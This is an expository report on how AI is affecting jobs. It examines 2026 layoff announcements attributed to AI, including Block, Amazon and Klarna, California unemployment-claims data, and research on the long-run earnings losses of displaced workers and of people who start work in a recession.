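Ahn and Carollo report recent signs of recovery in job-finding and job-switching among workers with high AI exposure and adoption, and suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about what to hire for. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that junior vacancies in exposed occupations stabilised sooner than senior ones.

Tucker found that the hiring rate for young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but this was because those industries employed fewer of them. Suppose an industry with 100 young workers goes from hiring 40 a year to hiring 35, so its hiring rate drops from 40% to 35%. Once the number of young workers has fallen to 88, 35 hires a year bring the rate back to about 40%, though the industry is still hiring five fewer young workers a year.

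The employment shortfall in the ADP data grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026. Irwin and Brown report that over the same twelve months, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021 in industries where AI use is widespread, but had barely changed in the economy as a whole.

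## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Economy-wide data show little sign that AI has increased layoffs, but some companies have dismissed thousands of people at once and named AI as the reason. Between January and November 2026, American employers cited AI in 142,393 announced job cuts, about 21% of the total. These announcements are the most direct evidence that AI is displacing existing workers as well as keeping new ones from being hired, but they are companies' own accounts of their motives, written partly for investors.

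### The Challenger count

The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of that month's total. Employers have cited AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023, two-thirds of them in 2026.

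| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June–July | 79,278 | 24,999 | 32% |
| August–October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| Total | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

May's figure in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) is the highest for any month so far. The share of layoffs that employers attributed to AI had dropped to 3% by October and was back at 28% in November. These swings probably reflect when a few large companies chose to make announcements, since AI systems did not become less capable over the summer and then recover.

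One company may explain much of November's rise. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said that month it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI as one reason. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 16,807 job cuts at consumer products companies in November, the most in any month since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of these cuts are Procter & Gamble's, a large part of the latest AI figure consists of jobs that will disappear gradually over about four years.

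Some of these jobs may disappear without layoffs. Shrinking by 20% to 30% over four years means losing between 5% and 9% of the workforce each year, and many manufacturers lose more people than that through resignations and retirements. The Challenger count mixes layoffs with cuts made through attrition, and cuts due soon with cuts due years later, according to a guide to the figures from CME Group, which runs futures exchanges. It also omits jobs that a company eliminates in small batches. The AI total is therefore not an exact count of layoffs, though news reports often call it one.

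The cuts that employers attributed to AI in eleven months come to less than 1% of US layoffs over the same period, since BLS's turnover survey typically records more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges a month. November's jump in announcements coincided with a fall in new claims for unemployment benefits to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Total employment fell by 6,000 that month, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), but the unemployment rate also fell, to 4%.

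Cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 compared with the first eleven months of 2025, while total announced cuts fell 41%. Much of that fall occurred because mass dismissals of American federal workers had raised the 2025 total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes about 315,000 of that year's cuts to the federal cost-cutting drive and its knock-on effects. Even excluding these, cuts for reasons other than AI fell by nearly a third. Either AI caused new layoffs while other layoffs declined, or employers started to blame AI for cuts they would once have called restructuring.

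### Block

The payments company Block made one of the largest cuts, relative to its size, that a well-known employer has attributed to AI. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told staff that Block would go from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* reported that most of the layoffs would take place within the first quarter. Dorsey argued that AI tools now let a much smaller team build and run the company, according to Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026). Block wasn't in obvious trouble, and Dorsey told shareholders that 2025 had been a strong year.

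Attrition could not have reduced staff by that much so quickly. If 15% of Block's staff left each year and the company replaced none of them, it would have needed more than three years to shrink by 40%.

Block's history suggests motives other than AI for its layoffs. It had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and more than 12,000 three years later, and Dorsey has acknowledged that it hired too many people during the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024, while its share price lagged, and had already cut jobs in several rounds. It had also invested heavily in AI, including its own tool, Goose. Kurtenbach (2026) reported that the shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the day after the announcement.

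In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before the layoffs and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). If Block keeps this up without rebuilding its workforce, it will be hard to argue that it needed the 4,000 people it laid off. That wouldn't prove that AI replaced them, because a company that had over-hired by that many people could also have dismissed them without slowing down.

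### Amazon and Klarna

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has given different explanations for the company's job cuts. In June 2025 he told employees that AI would probably reduce the number of corporate staff over the next few years. That October the company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. Shortly after the announcement, Jassy told investors that years of rapid growth had left Amazon with too many people and layers of management, and that neither money nor AI was behind the cuts, at least for the moment. In January 2026 Amazon cut about 16,000 more corporate jobs, while saying that it would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic.

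The June statement alone makes these look like AI layoffs, while the October statement makes them look like a correction of past hiring. Both explanations could be true, because a company that expects to need fewer people soon has less reason to keep surplus staff now.

The Swedish payments company Klarna shrank mainly through attrition. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in December 2024 that Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier and had gone from around 4,500 employees to 3,500. He said about a fifth of the staff left each year, as at other technology companies, and that AI could do much of their work. Klarna had laid off about a tenth of its workforce in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but it did not need another round of layoffs for this reduction.

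In 2025 Siemiatkowski conceded that the pursuit of lower costs had harmed the quality of customer service, and Klarna began recruiting people for that work again. The reversal was relatively cheap because the company had paid no severance and had no dismissed employees to win back. But the people Klarna would have hired in 2024 without the hiring freeze missed out on those jobs, and no count of announced job cuts includes them.

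Block and Klarna are in the same industry, and their chief executives made similar claims about AI. The main difference is speed. Klarna shrank by 22% in about a year, roughly the rate at which its employees normally leave, whereas Block wanted to cut 40% of its staff within months.

### AI washing

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts it made for other reasons. Companies do this, Brookings pointed out, because AI is a more flattering explanation than over-hiring.

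Investors can reward companies for attributing layoffs to AI. Block's shares jumped the day after its layoff announcement. CBS News cites the more extreme example of Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% when it said it would move from footwear into AI. Allbirds' case doesn't involve layoffs, but it shows how much a company can gain by associating itself with AI.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that labour-market data don't show AI replacing workers en masse (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). This is a good reason to doubt claims of mass replacement, but not to dismiss every company's explanation, because even if employers were truthful about 142,393 cuts, the effect on national layoffs would be hard to see.

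Companies can also have reasons to play down AI's role. Telling employees that software will replace their colleagues may frighten those who stay and attract criticism from politicians and customers. The Challenger count could therefore be too low as well as too high. Jassy's denial in October 2025, for example, would keep those layoffs out of the AI category even if expectations about AI had influenced them.

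Companies can also lay off workers because of AI without using it to do their work. According to CBS News, some technology companies say they are moving money from payroll to investment in AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, argues that the money for the eliminated roles is going to AI whether or not AI is replacing the jobs. For example, a company that dismisses recruiters to pay for computer chips may have no software that can recruit, so it would be misleading to say that the recruiters' jobs were automated. Such layoffs depend on how much companies want to spend on AI, so they could stop if investment slows, even as the technology improves.

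### Cuts made in anticipation of AI

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed executives in December 2025 and found that most had cut staff because of what they expected AI to do. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

Davenport and Srinivasan's survey is better evidence about why employers are cutting staff than about how many people they have dismissed. Each executive counts equally in the results, whether they cut five posts or five thousand, and a company can also reduce its staff by leaving posts empty. The first result could therefore be consistent with the payroll data, in which separations have not risen.

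In the New York Fed's 2026 survey of businesses, far more firms had retrained workers because of AI than had replaced them, and 15% of service firms were hiring fewer people. This agrees with the Anthropic interviews described earlier, in which most companies were hiring less and hardly any had eliminated a job that someone held. Employers may still dismiss the workers they retrain, but firms that expected to do so soon would have little reason to pay for the training.

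A bookkeeper who loses a job because managers expect software to keep the books next year is a displaced worker, with the same risk of long-run losses as one whom software has already replaced. Critics of AI washing sometimes treat such anticipatory cuts as another form of it, because the technology named in the announcement isn't yet doing the work. But the expectation still caused the layoff, even if it turns out to be wrong.

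A job is unlikely to come back if AI is already doing the work, but if managers only predicted that it would, they may have to recruit again. International Business Times UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (2026) reports that some companies have done so after AI layoffs failed to produce the expected savings. Rehiring helps the occupation recover, but the company may not choose the same people, and those it dismissed may have taken worse jobs or moved away by then.

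Employers can also lay off workers before AI does their work, because they decide how many workers they want partly by guessing what AI will do. If many employers become confident in AI at the same time, demand for workers in an occupation could fall faster than attrition shrinks its workforce, even while AI still does little of the work.

### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment claims provide a check that doesn't depend on employers' explanations. The California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, has built a monthly tracker of these claims with the state's employment department. Claimants choose their last occupation from a list when they apply. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matches each occupation to two scores for AI exposure, the Eloundou measure and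 one based on Anthropic's records of Claude use. Occupations in the top quarter of scores, such as software developers and customer service representatives, count as highly exposed.

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. On the Eloundou measure of exposure, highly exposed workers filed 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The newest update of the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which covers October, reports a three-month average of about 49,800 claims a month from these workers, down 1.3% from September. On the Claude-based measure, the average was about 64,500, down 2%. Both changes are within the usual range.

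People with a bachelor's degree are an exception. Their claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, then fell to about 16,000 by May 2026, still above the pre-pandemic level. Claims by graduates from occupations with little exposure rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed workers rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and have stayed higher relative to the rest of the state. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the information and professional services industries.

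The timing of the initial rise in claims fits a technology slump better than it fits AI. Claims peaked eight months after ChatGPT's release, when few businesses had adopted language models, and the average AI exposure of Bay Area claimants had begun to rise several months before the release. Technology companies were then reversing their pandemic hiring. Hyman and colleagues accept this explanation for the initial rise but find it less convincing as a reason that claims remained high in 2025 and 2026. They see the later claims as a possible early sign of AI-related layoffs, but stress that the data are descriptive and that higher interest rates or other economic changes could also be responsible.

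If employers are right, the fall in these groups' employment in AI-exposed jobs reflects some layoffs as well as reduced hiring. The payroll data on total separations could not show this.

The researchers also tested whether the tracker can detect layoffs of this kind. They chose six large employers that had announced layoffs plausibly linked to AI between March 2024 and April 2025, and used the legally required layoff notices to find the dates. Claims from these employers were about 100 a week before the layoffs. They rose sharply in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for several weeks, and a disproportionate number came from highly exposed workers. About 58% of the people affected claimed benefits within ten weeks. The test shows that claims data can reveal large layoffs in exposed occupations, but not that AI caused them, because the researchers chose the employers partly based on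 what the companies had said.

A single large layoff can still fail to show up in the statewide figures. If all 4,000 people whom Block dismissed had lived in California, worked in highly exposed occupations and claimed benefits at the 58% rate, they would have filed about 2,300 claims. That would have raised a three-month average of some 50,000 claims a month by about 1.5%, roughly as much as the ordinary change from September to October. The absence of a statewide surge is therefore much stronger evidence against a wave of AI layoffs than against a few dozen large ones spread over several years.

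Claims data also omit many people who lose their jobs. Some don't claim because they find new work quickly, leave the labour force or don't know that they can. Others are ineligible, including the self-employed, gig workers, people without the required legal status and young workers who haven't worked long enough or earned enough. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among young people from exposed occupations, but they point out that young people seldom claim. The tracker also can't detect the decline in entry-level hiring, because graduates who haven't been hired have no job loss to report.

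## What a mass layoff costs the workers who lose their jobs

Economists have followed workers for up to two decades after mass layoffs in the United States and Europe. Most found new jobs, but years later they commonly earned 10% to 20% less than they would have if they had kept their old jobs, and workers in depressed regions lost more. Nearly all of this evidence comes from layoffs unrelated to AI.

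### Measuring the loss

Subtracting a worker's new pay from their old pay understates the cost of a layoff. The worker would probably have received pay rises if they had stayed. Their old pay may also have already fallen, because a failing firm often lays people off temporarily before it dismisses them for good. Economists therefore compare displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs over the same years.

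*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) set the pattern for later studies. It used a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workforce from the state's unemployment insurance records, which list each worker's employer and quarterly earnings. The sample was limited to people born between 1930 and 1959 who had worked for one firm since at least 1974, so anyone who left between 1980 and 1986 had at least six years' tenure. The records don't include reasons for leaving, so the study counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak, since most people who leave such a firm don't go by choice.

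They then estimated an equation of this form:

earnings of worker *i* in quarter *t* = *αᵢ* + *γₜ* + *βxᵢₜ* + *δₖ* + error

Here *αᵢ* is the worker's usual earnings, *γₜ* is the effect of that quarter on everyone's earnings, and *βxᵢₜ* adjusts for age and sex. *δₖ* applies only to people who left their firm. It measures the gap between their actual and expected earnings *k* quarters after they left, or before they left if *k* is negative.

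The estimate measures each worker's earnings against their own past earnings, so it isn't distorted when a firm dismisses its lowest-paid workers. Dismissing workers whose pay was growing slowly could still distort it, so the researchers also let each worker's earnings follow a separate trend, which made the estimated loss slightly larger.

Six years after a mass layoff, displaced workers earned about 25% less than expected, and their earnings had barely recovered since the third year. The losses began about three years before they left their jobs. An estimate that used only the final year of earnings before the layoff would have put the loss at about half that size.

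Among people who left firms that weren't shrinking so fast, earnings fell by half as much and recovered within three to five years. This group includes both people who resigned and people who were dismissed individually, so it doesn't measure the effect of attrition alone, but it suggests that leaving a job is far less harmful outside a mass layoff.

Mass layoffs also hurt the workers who stayed. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with coworkers who had kept their jobs, the estimated earnings loss was about a fifth smaller, because the coworkers' earnings had also fallen behind those of other Pennsylvanians.

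The estimated loss depends heavily on the comparison group. In the Pennsylvania study, that group included only people who stayed with one employer until the end of 1986. They had steadier careers than most workers can expect, which makes displaced workers look worse off. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, found that this kind of requirement can double the estimated loss. The 25% figure is therefore probably towards the top of the plausible range, even for Pennsylvania.

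### Recessions, booms and a worked example

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter used national Social Security records to follow men aged 50 or under who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005. Each had worked at least three years for the same firm, which had 50 or more employees. Men who lost their jobs in an expansion earned 25% less than expected in the first year and about 10% less ten to twenty years later. Those who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less than expected in the first year and 15% to 20% less ten to twenty years later.

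To express twenty years of losses as one sum, Davis and von Wachter discount them at 5% a year, because money lost later matters less than money lost now. If *L₁* is the loss in the year of the layoff and *L₂₀* the loss nineteen years later, then

present value = *L₁* + *L₂*/1.05 + *L₃*/1.05² + … + *L₂₀*/1.05¹⁹

For a worker earning $80,000 a year, a 10% loss in the tenth year is $8,000, or about $5,160 after discounting. Davis and von Wachter found an average loss over all twenty years of 1.71 years of previous pay, or $136,800 for this worker. The table shows how the loss varies with the national unemployment rate in the year of the layoff.

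| Unemployment rate | Loss in years of previous pay | Loss on a salary of $80,000 | Share of expected 20-year earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $84,800 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | $124,800 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | $126,400 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | $165,600 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $225,600 | 19.8% |

Severance of three months' pay would give this worker $20,000, less than a quarter of the smallest loss in the table. Employers choosing between a layoff and a hiring freeze therefore bear only a small part of the layoff's cost.

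With American unemployment at 4%, the top row seems to apply to 2026, but it may be too optimistic. In the years that Davis and von Wachter studied, low unemployment usually meant that employers were hiring freely. In today's low-hire, low-fire market, someone who loses a job may have as much trouble finding another as unemployed people had in weaker years.

Women lost about 1.5 years of their previous pay, nearly as much as men did relative to theirs. Men in their twenties lost about 10% of what they would have earned over the next twenty years, and men in their fifties lost 24% of what they would have earned over the next ten.

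These estimates also depend on the comparison group, which leaves out people who quit or lost their jobs in smaller layoffs. Including them lowers the estimated loss by about a quarter. Davis and von Wachter think the higher figures are closer to the truth, partly because they get similar results by comparing everyone at firms that had mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at firms that didn't.

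### Why earnings stay low

At first, displaced workers earn less mainly because they are out of work or working fewer hours. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) measures hours and wages separately, using data from Washington State, where employers report both. It covers workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010 after at least six years with one employer. Lost hours explained almost all of the earnings loss in the first year. Five years after the layoff, earnings were still 16% below those of the comparison group, and lower hourly wages accounted for about 70% of that gap.

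The researchers then split the fall in hourly wages into three parts:

change in wage = change in employer premium + change in match value + direct effect

Lachowska and colleagues divide the wage loss into three parts. They attribute about 17% to lost employer premiums, the extra that some firms pay everyone compared with what other firms pay similar people. They attribute another 57% to lost matches, meaning the value a worker had to a particular employer beyond that premium, for instance because their skills suited the firm. The remaining 26% is the direct effect, which covers everything else, such as lost seniority or the stigma of having been laid off. About 70% of the displaced workers had moved to employers that generally paid at least as well as their old ones, and they still took large wage cuts.

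Employers account for much more of the wage loss in Germany than in Washington. *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2022) used three decades of German social security records and found that moves to lower-paying employers explain most of the loss. These moves also explain much of why losses are about twice as large in recessions, when better-paying firms do less of the hiring. Bertheau and colleagues find that the share of wage losses due to employer premiums ranges from 35% in Spain to almost all in Portugal. Schmieder and colleagues attribute part of the difference from the Washington results to how well the old employers had paid, since workers who leave a high-paying firm have more pay to lose.

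Time without work also has a lasting effect on wages. In the German data, people who took longer to find a job ended up with lower wages, and nearly half of this effect came from their taking jobs at worse-paying firms. Unemployment insurance does little to offset these losses because it stops when people take a new job, even if it pays less. Schmieder and colleagues calculate that it replaces only about a quarter of displaced workers' lost earnings in Germany.

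Workers can also lose the value of skills specific to their occupation or industry. Six years after losing their jobs, displaced manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania earned about 20% less than expected if they had found another job in manufacturing, and 38% less if they had to leave the sector. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) examined whether new technology makes these losses worse. They measured technological change by how much computer and software requirements in each occupation's job advertisements grew between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with displaced workers' earnings before and after they lost their jobs.

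Braxton and Taska found the largest losses in the occupations whose requirements had changed most. They argue that new jobs in the old occupation require skills the displaced worker lacks, so the worker moves to a lower-paying occupation where the old skills are still useful. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. This share overlaps with those that Lachowska and colleagues report, because someone who changes occupation usually also loses a good match, so the percentages can't be added.

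In Braxton and Taska's account, technology can increase a worker's losses from a layoff even if it did not cause the layoff. For example, a bookkeeper whose employer goes bankrupt could lose more than bookkeepers once did if the remaining bookkeeping jobs now require experience with AI tools.

In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues matched the text of patents to the tasks in each job. They found that technologies that replace labour were followed by lower earnings growth and more job loss among workers of all kinds. Technologies that make labour more productive raised total employment in the occupation but reduced earnings growth for its older and highly paid workers. Experienced workers can therefore lose from a new technology even while employers hire more people to do the same job.

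### Differences between countries

Bertheau and colleagues used the same method to study Austria, Denmark, France, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. They matched each displaced worker with a similar worker in the same industry and allowed the comparison workers to change jobs later. Five years after a mass layoff, displaced workers earned about 10% less than their matches in Denmark and Sweden and about 30% less in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Losses in France were close to the Scandinavian ones, and losses in Austria fell between the two groups.

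Most of the difference comes from whether people work again. In the three southern countries, displaced workers were 20 percentage points more likely than their counterparts to be out of work five years later, compared with about 5 points in Sweden, Denmark and France. Many in the south, particularly women, had left the labour market permanently. Among people who found work, daily wages were between 4% (Denmark) and 17% (Spain) lower.

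VATT (2022), the Finnish research institute where one of the researchers works, suggested that labour market policies could narrow these gaps. Denmark and Sweden are known for spending heavily on retraining and job search, but the seven countries differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gaps such spending would close.

### Deaths and effects on families

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked the Pennsylvania earnings records to Social Security death records up to 2006. Men with long tenure who lost their jobs in a mass layoff had a death rate 50% to 100% higher than expected in the years just afterward. The difference shrank with time, but was still 10% to 15% after twenty years. If the increase lasted for the rest of their lives, men who lost their jobs at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years sooner on average.

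Deaths at these ages are rare, so the absolute risk was small. Fewer than 4 in 1,000 men who hadn't been through a mass layoff died each year between 1987 and 1993. Even doubling that rate would add fewer than 4 deaths a year per 1,000 displaced men.

To check whether the results arose because firms dismissed people who were already ill, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at other firms. The results were consistent with the main estimates, which would be hard to explain if firms had simply picked out the sick. They calculate that lower average earnings could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run rise in deaths. Men who lost their jobs near retirement, when many could draw on pensions and public health insurance, showed little long-run effect.

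Pennsylvania had an exceptionally severe recession in the early 1980s, and Sullivan and von Wachter accept that their estimates may be somewhat too high for the average displaced worker. Studies in Sweden and Norway, which have universal health care, also found more deaths in the years after a layoff, but one in Finland found no increase.

Layoffs affect workers' families as well. According to the research that Davis and von Wachter review, children do worse at school in the short run after a parent loses a job, and sons whose fathers suffer a lasting fall in earnings have poorer earnings prospects themselves. Households, especially those on low incomes, also cut their spending, though few studies have followed spending long enough to show whether it recovers.

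### Would workers displaced by AI lose as much?

Nobody has yet measured the long-run losses of workers displaced by AI. ChatGPT is only four years old, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have so far kept their jobs at about the same rate as everyone else. The nearest substitute is a Goldman Sachs study of earlier technologies, reported in Fortune (2026). The bank's researchers followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations and identified the occupations that lost the most jobs to technology in each decade since 1980.

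People displaced from occupations that technology is shrinking took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3% more when they found it. Over the following ten years, Fortune reports, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Their shortfall relative to people who had never lost a job was therefore about twice that of other displaced workers.

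Workers laid off because of AI may have shorter service than those in the classic studies. Davis and von Wachter's sample is limited to men with at least three years' tenure at a fairly large firm, so it represents only about a third of men aged 50 or under in the industries they cover. Block's 2026 layoffs met the usual definition of a mass layoff, but the company had more than doubled in size since 2019, so most of its staff couldn't have had the six years' service that Jacobson and colleagues required. Davis and von Wachter still find losses among men with shorter tenure, slightly smaller at three to five years and noticeable even below three.

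The Pennsylvania figure also partly reflects weak local labour markets. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the average long-term loss would have been 30% smaller, or about 17% instead of 25%, if the whole state had had as strong a labour market as Philadelphia. The lower figure is close to the 16% loss in Washington State and to the result for Connecticut in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, which found earnings still down by as much as 15% after six years. For an American with long service who loses a job in an ordinary region, around 15% is a better guide than 25%.

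Office workers may lose less than factory workers, but the evidence is mixed. Five years after losing their jobs, Pennsylvania workers from finance and services were earning about $2,530 a year less than expected, compared with $11,200 less for those from primary metals such as steel. (Median earnings in the sample were about $23,000.) But the percentage loss across all non-manufacturing industries was nearly the same as in manufacturing.

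*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) gives the best reason to think that many AI-exposed workers would cope better than the steelworkers did. It scores 356 occupations on workers' savings, age and transferable skills, and on local population density. According to Fintech News, 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter are in occupations that score above the median. But 6.1 million people, about 4% of the workforce, are in occupations that are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Manning and Aguirre find that most of these are clerical and administrative.

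Their index is a prediction based on workers' circumstances, and some of those circumstances may help workers less than it implies. Savings let a programmer search for longer, but they don't restore the value of skills that employers no longer want. Transferable skills are less useful if AI is reducing demand in similar occupations too. Bana, who studied displaced workers across American states, found that people from shrinking occupations were out of work for longer and earned less once they found jobs.

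Forecasts of what AI layoffs would cost workers also depend on which estimates of lost pay researchers choose. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), which models the effects of rapid AI adoption, uses an American survey of displaced workers to calculate how much of their old pay they keep in a new job. Younger workers keep about 95%, mid-career workers 92% and older workers 74%. The calculation covers only people who have found work, and it compares their new pay with their old pay rather than with what they would be earning by now if they had kept their old jobs, so it misses much of the loss that long-run studies count.

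Retraining could recover some of the loss. A study of federally funded training, described in Harvard Gazette (2025), compared people moving into and out of AI-exposed occupations and found that the programmes helped displaced workers in all groups. If Braxton and Taska are right that missing skills push people out of their old occupations, training workers for the new version of their old job may help more than training them for a different one.

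Each worker's loss also depends on how many others are looking for work at the same time. In Davis and von Wachter's data, each additional percentage point of unemployment goes with a further loss of about 0.23 years' pay, or $18,400 for someone on $80,000. If a few large AI layoffs were spread over several years, most displaced workers would have the smaller losses near the top of the table above. If employers in many industries dismissed people at once and unemployment passed 8%, many more workers would be displaced, and each would lose more than twice as much.

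## What starting work in a recession costs graduates

Nobody has yet followed people whom AI kept out of work for long enough to measure what it cost them. The nearest evidence comes from people who left education during recessions, when employers also cut hiring. *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020) reports that they typically start out earning 10% to 15% less than people who entered in better years, and that most of the gap closes within ten to fifteen years. Each of them loses less than a worker does in a mass layoff, but the number of entrants affected is far larger.

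### Comparing lucky and unlucky entrants

People who entered the labour market in 1982 and 1986 differ in more than luck, so most researchers compare regions as well as years. Von Wachter gives the usual equation:

earnings = usual earnings after *e* years + year effect + state effect + *βₑ* × unemployment rate at entry + error

Suppose unemployment rises by 5 percentage points in Michigan and 2 in Texas. If Michigan's new entrants then fall further behind Texas's than earlier entrants did, the equation attributes the extra gap to Michigan's 3 additional points. *βₑ* measures the effect of each point, *e* years after entry.

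Students might distort the comparison by staying in education until the economy improves, or by moving to another state. Researchers check for this by using the unemployment rate in the year a student was due to graduate, or by assigning people to the state where they were born. Neither adjustment changes the results much.

A weak job market in a graduate's first year also often continues into the second. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz separated the effects of the two and found that most of the damage came from conditions at the very start of a career. The same rise in unemployment two or three years into a career did much less harm.

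### How much entrants lose

In *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, Kahn (2010) followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. Each additional percentage point of national unemployment cut their initial wages by 6% to 7%, according to The New Republic's *What's the Cost of Graduating in 2009?*. Fifteen years later the loss was still 2.5%, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll*.

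Oreopoulos and colleagues used far more data, drawn from the tax records of Canadian men who left university between 1976 and 1995. A typical recession in Canada raised youth unemployment by about 5 points. Men who graduated in one earned about 9% less in their first year, 4% less after five years and 2% less after nine. Over ten years they lost about 5% of their earnings. The loss per point of unemployment looks much smaller than Kahn's partly because youth unemployment varies more than the national rate, and partly because the graduates Kahn studied started work around an unusually deep recession.

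Equitable Growth's *Are the advantages of a college degree declining?* reports a study by Altonji, Kahn and Speer in which a large recession cut American graduates' first-year earnings by 10% but their average earnings over ten years by only 1.8%. *A Lost Generation?* (Dahl, DeLeire and Schwabish, 2013) used Social Security earnings records and found that men's losses had only halved after ten years. Economists therefore agree fairly well on the first-year loss but much less on how quickly graduates recover.

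Starting work in a recession costs people without degrees more than it costs graduates. In *Unlucky Cohorts*, Schwandt and von Wachter (2018) studied everyone who entered the American labour market between 1976 and 2015. A moderate recession, in which unemployment rose by 3 percentage points, cut entrants' earnings by about 11% at first and 2.6% after ten years. College graduates lost about half as much as the average entrant, while people who hadn't finished high school lost the most. Non-white entrants also lost more than white entrants, mainly because they worked fewer weeks in the first few years.

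Unemployment insurance gave little help to any of these groups because few entrants qualify. Less educated entrants received more food assistance and public health insurance, but their poverty rates still rose.

### Why some graduates recover and others don't

In a recession the best-paying firms cut hiring most, so graduates start at worse employers. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that the first employer alone explains about half of the earnings loss. After a 5-point rise in unemployment, graduates whose first employer was in the top quarter for pay lost about 4% in their first year, compared with 12% for the others. Some of that difference may be because better-paying firms pick the most able applicants.

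Graduates then recover by changing jobs unusually often for four or five years and moving to better firms. After that, most of their recovery comes from pay rises at the firm they have reached, where graduates who started in better times have had longer to build up skills and seniority.

Oreopoulos and colleagues also predicted each man's earnings from his university, subject and length of study. The fifth with the highest predicted earnings lost about 7.5% in the first year but less than 2% after four years, because they moved quickly to better employers. The bottom fifth lost about 15% at first and were still 7.5% behind after ten years. They received fewer good offers, and moving becomes harder once people have a partner, children or a mortgage. Many apparently settled down before reaching a firm as good as the one they would have joined in a better year.

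The other main explanation is that beginners in worse jobs learn less. Kahn favours this account, and von Wachter describes a model in which people who start in lower-level jobs are promoted later and begin higher-level work with less practice at it. Time out of work can't explain the losses, because college graduates soon find jobs but their wages stay low.

Some graduates who start work in a recession never enter the career they missed. Von Wachter cites studies which found that Stanford MBA graduates who missed out on investment banking, and economists who missed out on academic posts, changed occupation permanently. In Japan, large employers recruit at university job fairs that graduates can't attend a second time, and those who missed out spent years in unstable or part-time work.

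### Health and family life

Schwandt and von Wachter (2020), in *Socio-Economic Decline and Death*, followed Americans who entered the labor market around the 1982 recession until they were 50. Their earnings had recovered by their mid-thirties but fell behind again in their mid-forties. They married and had children earlier, but later divorced more often and had smaller families.

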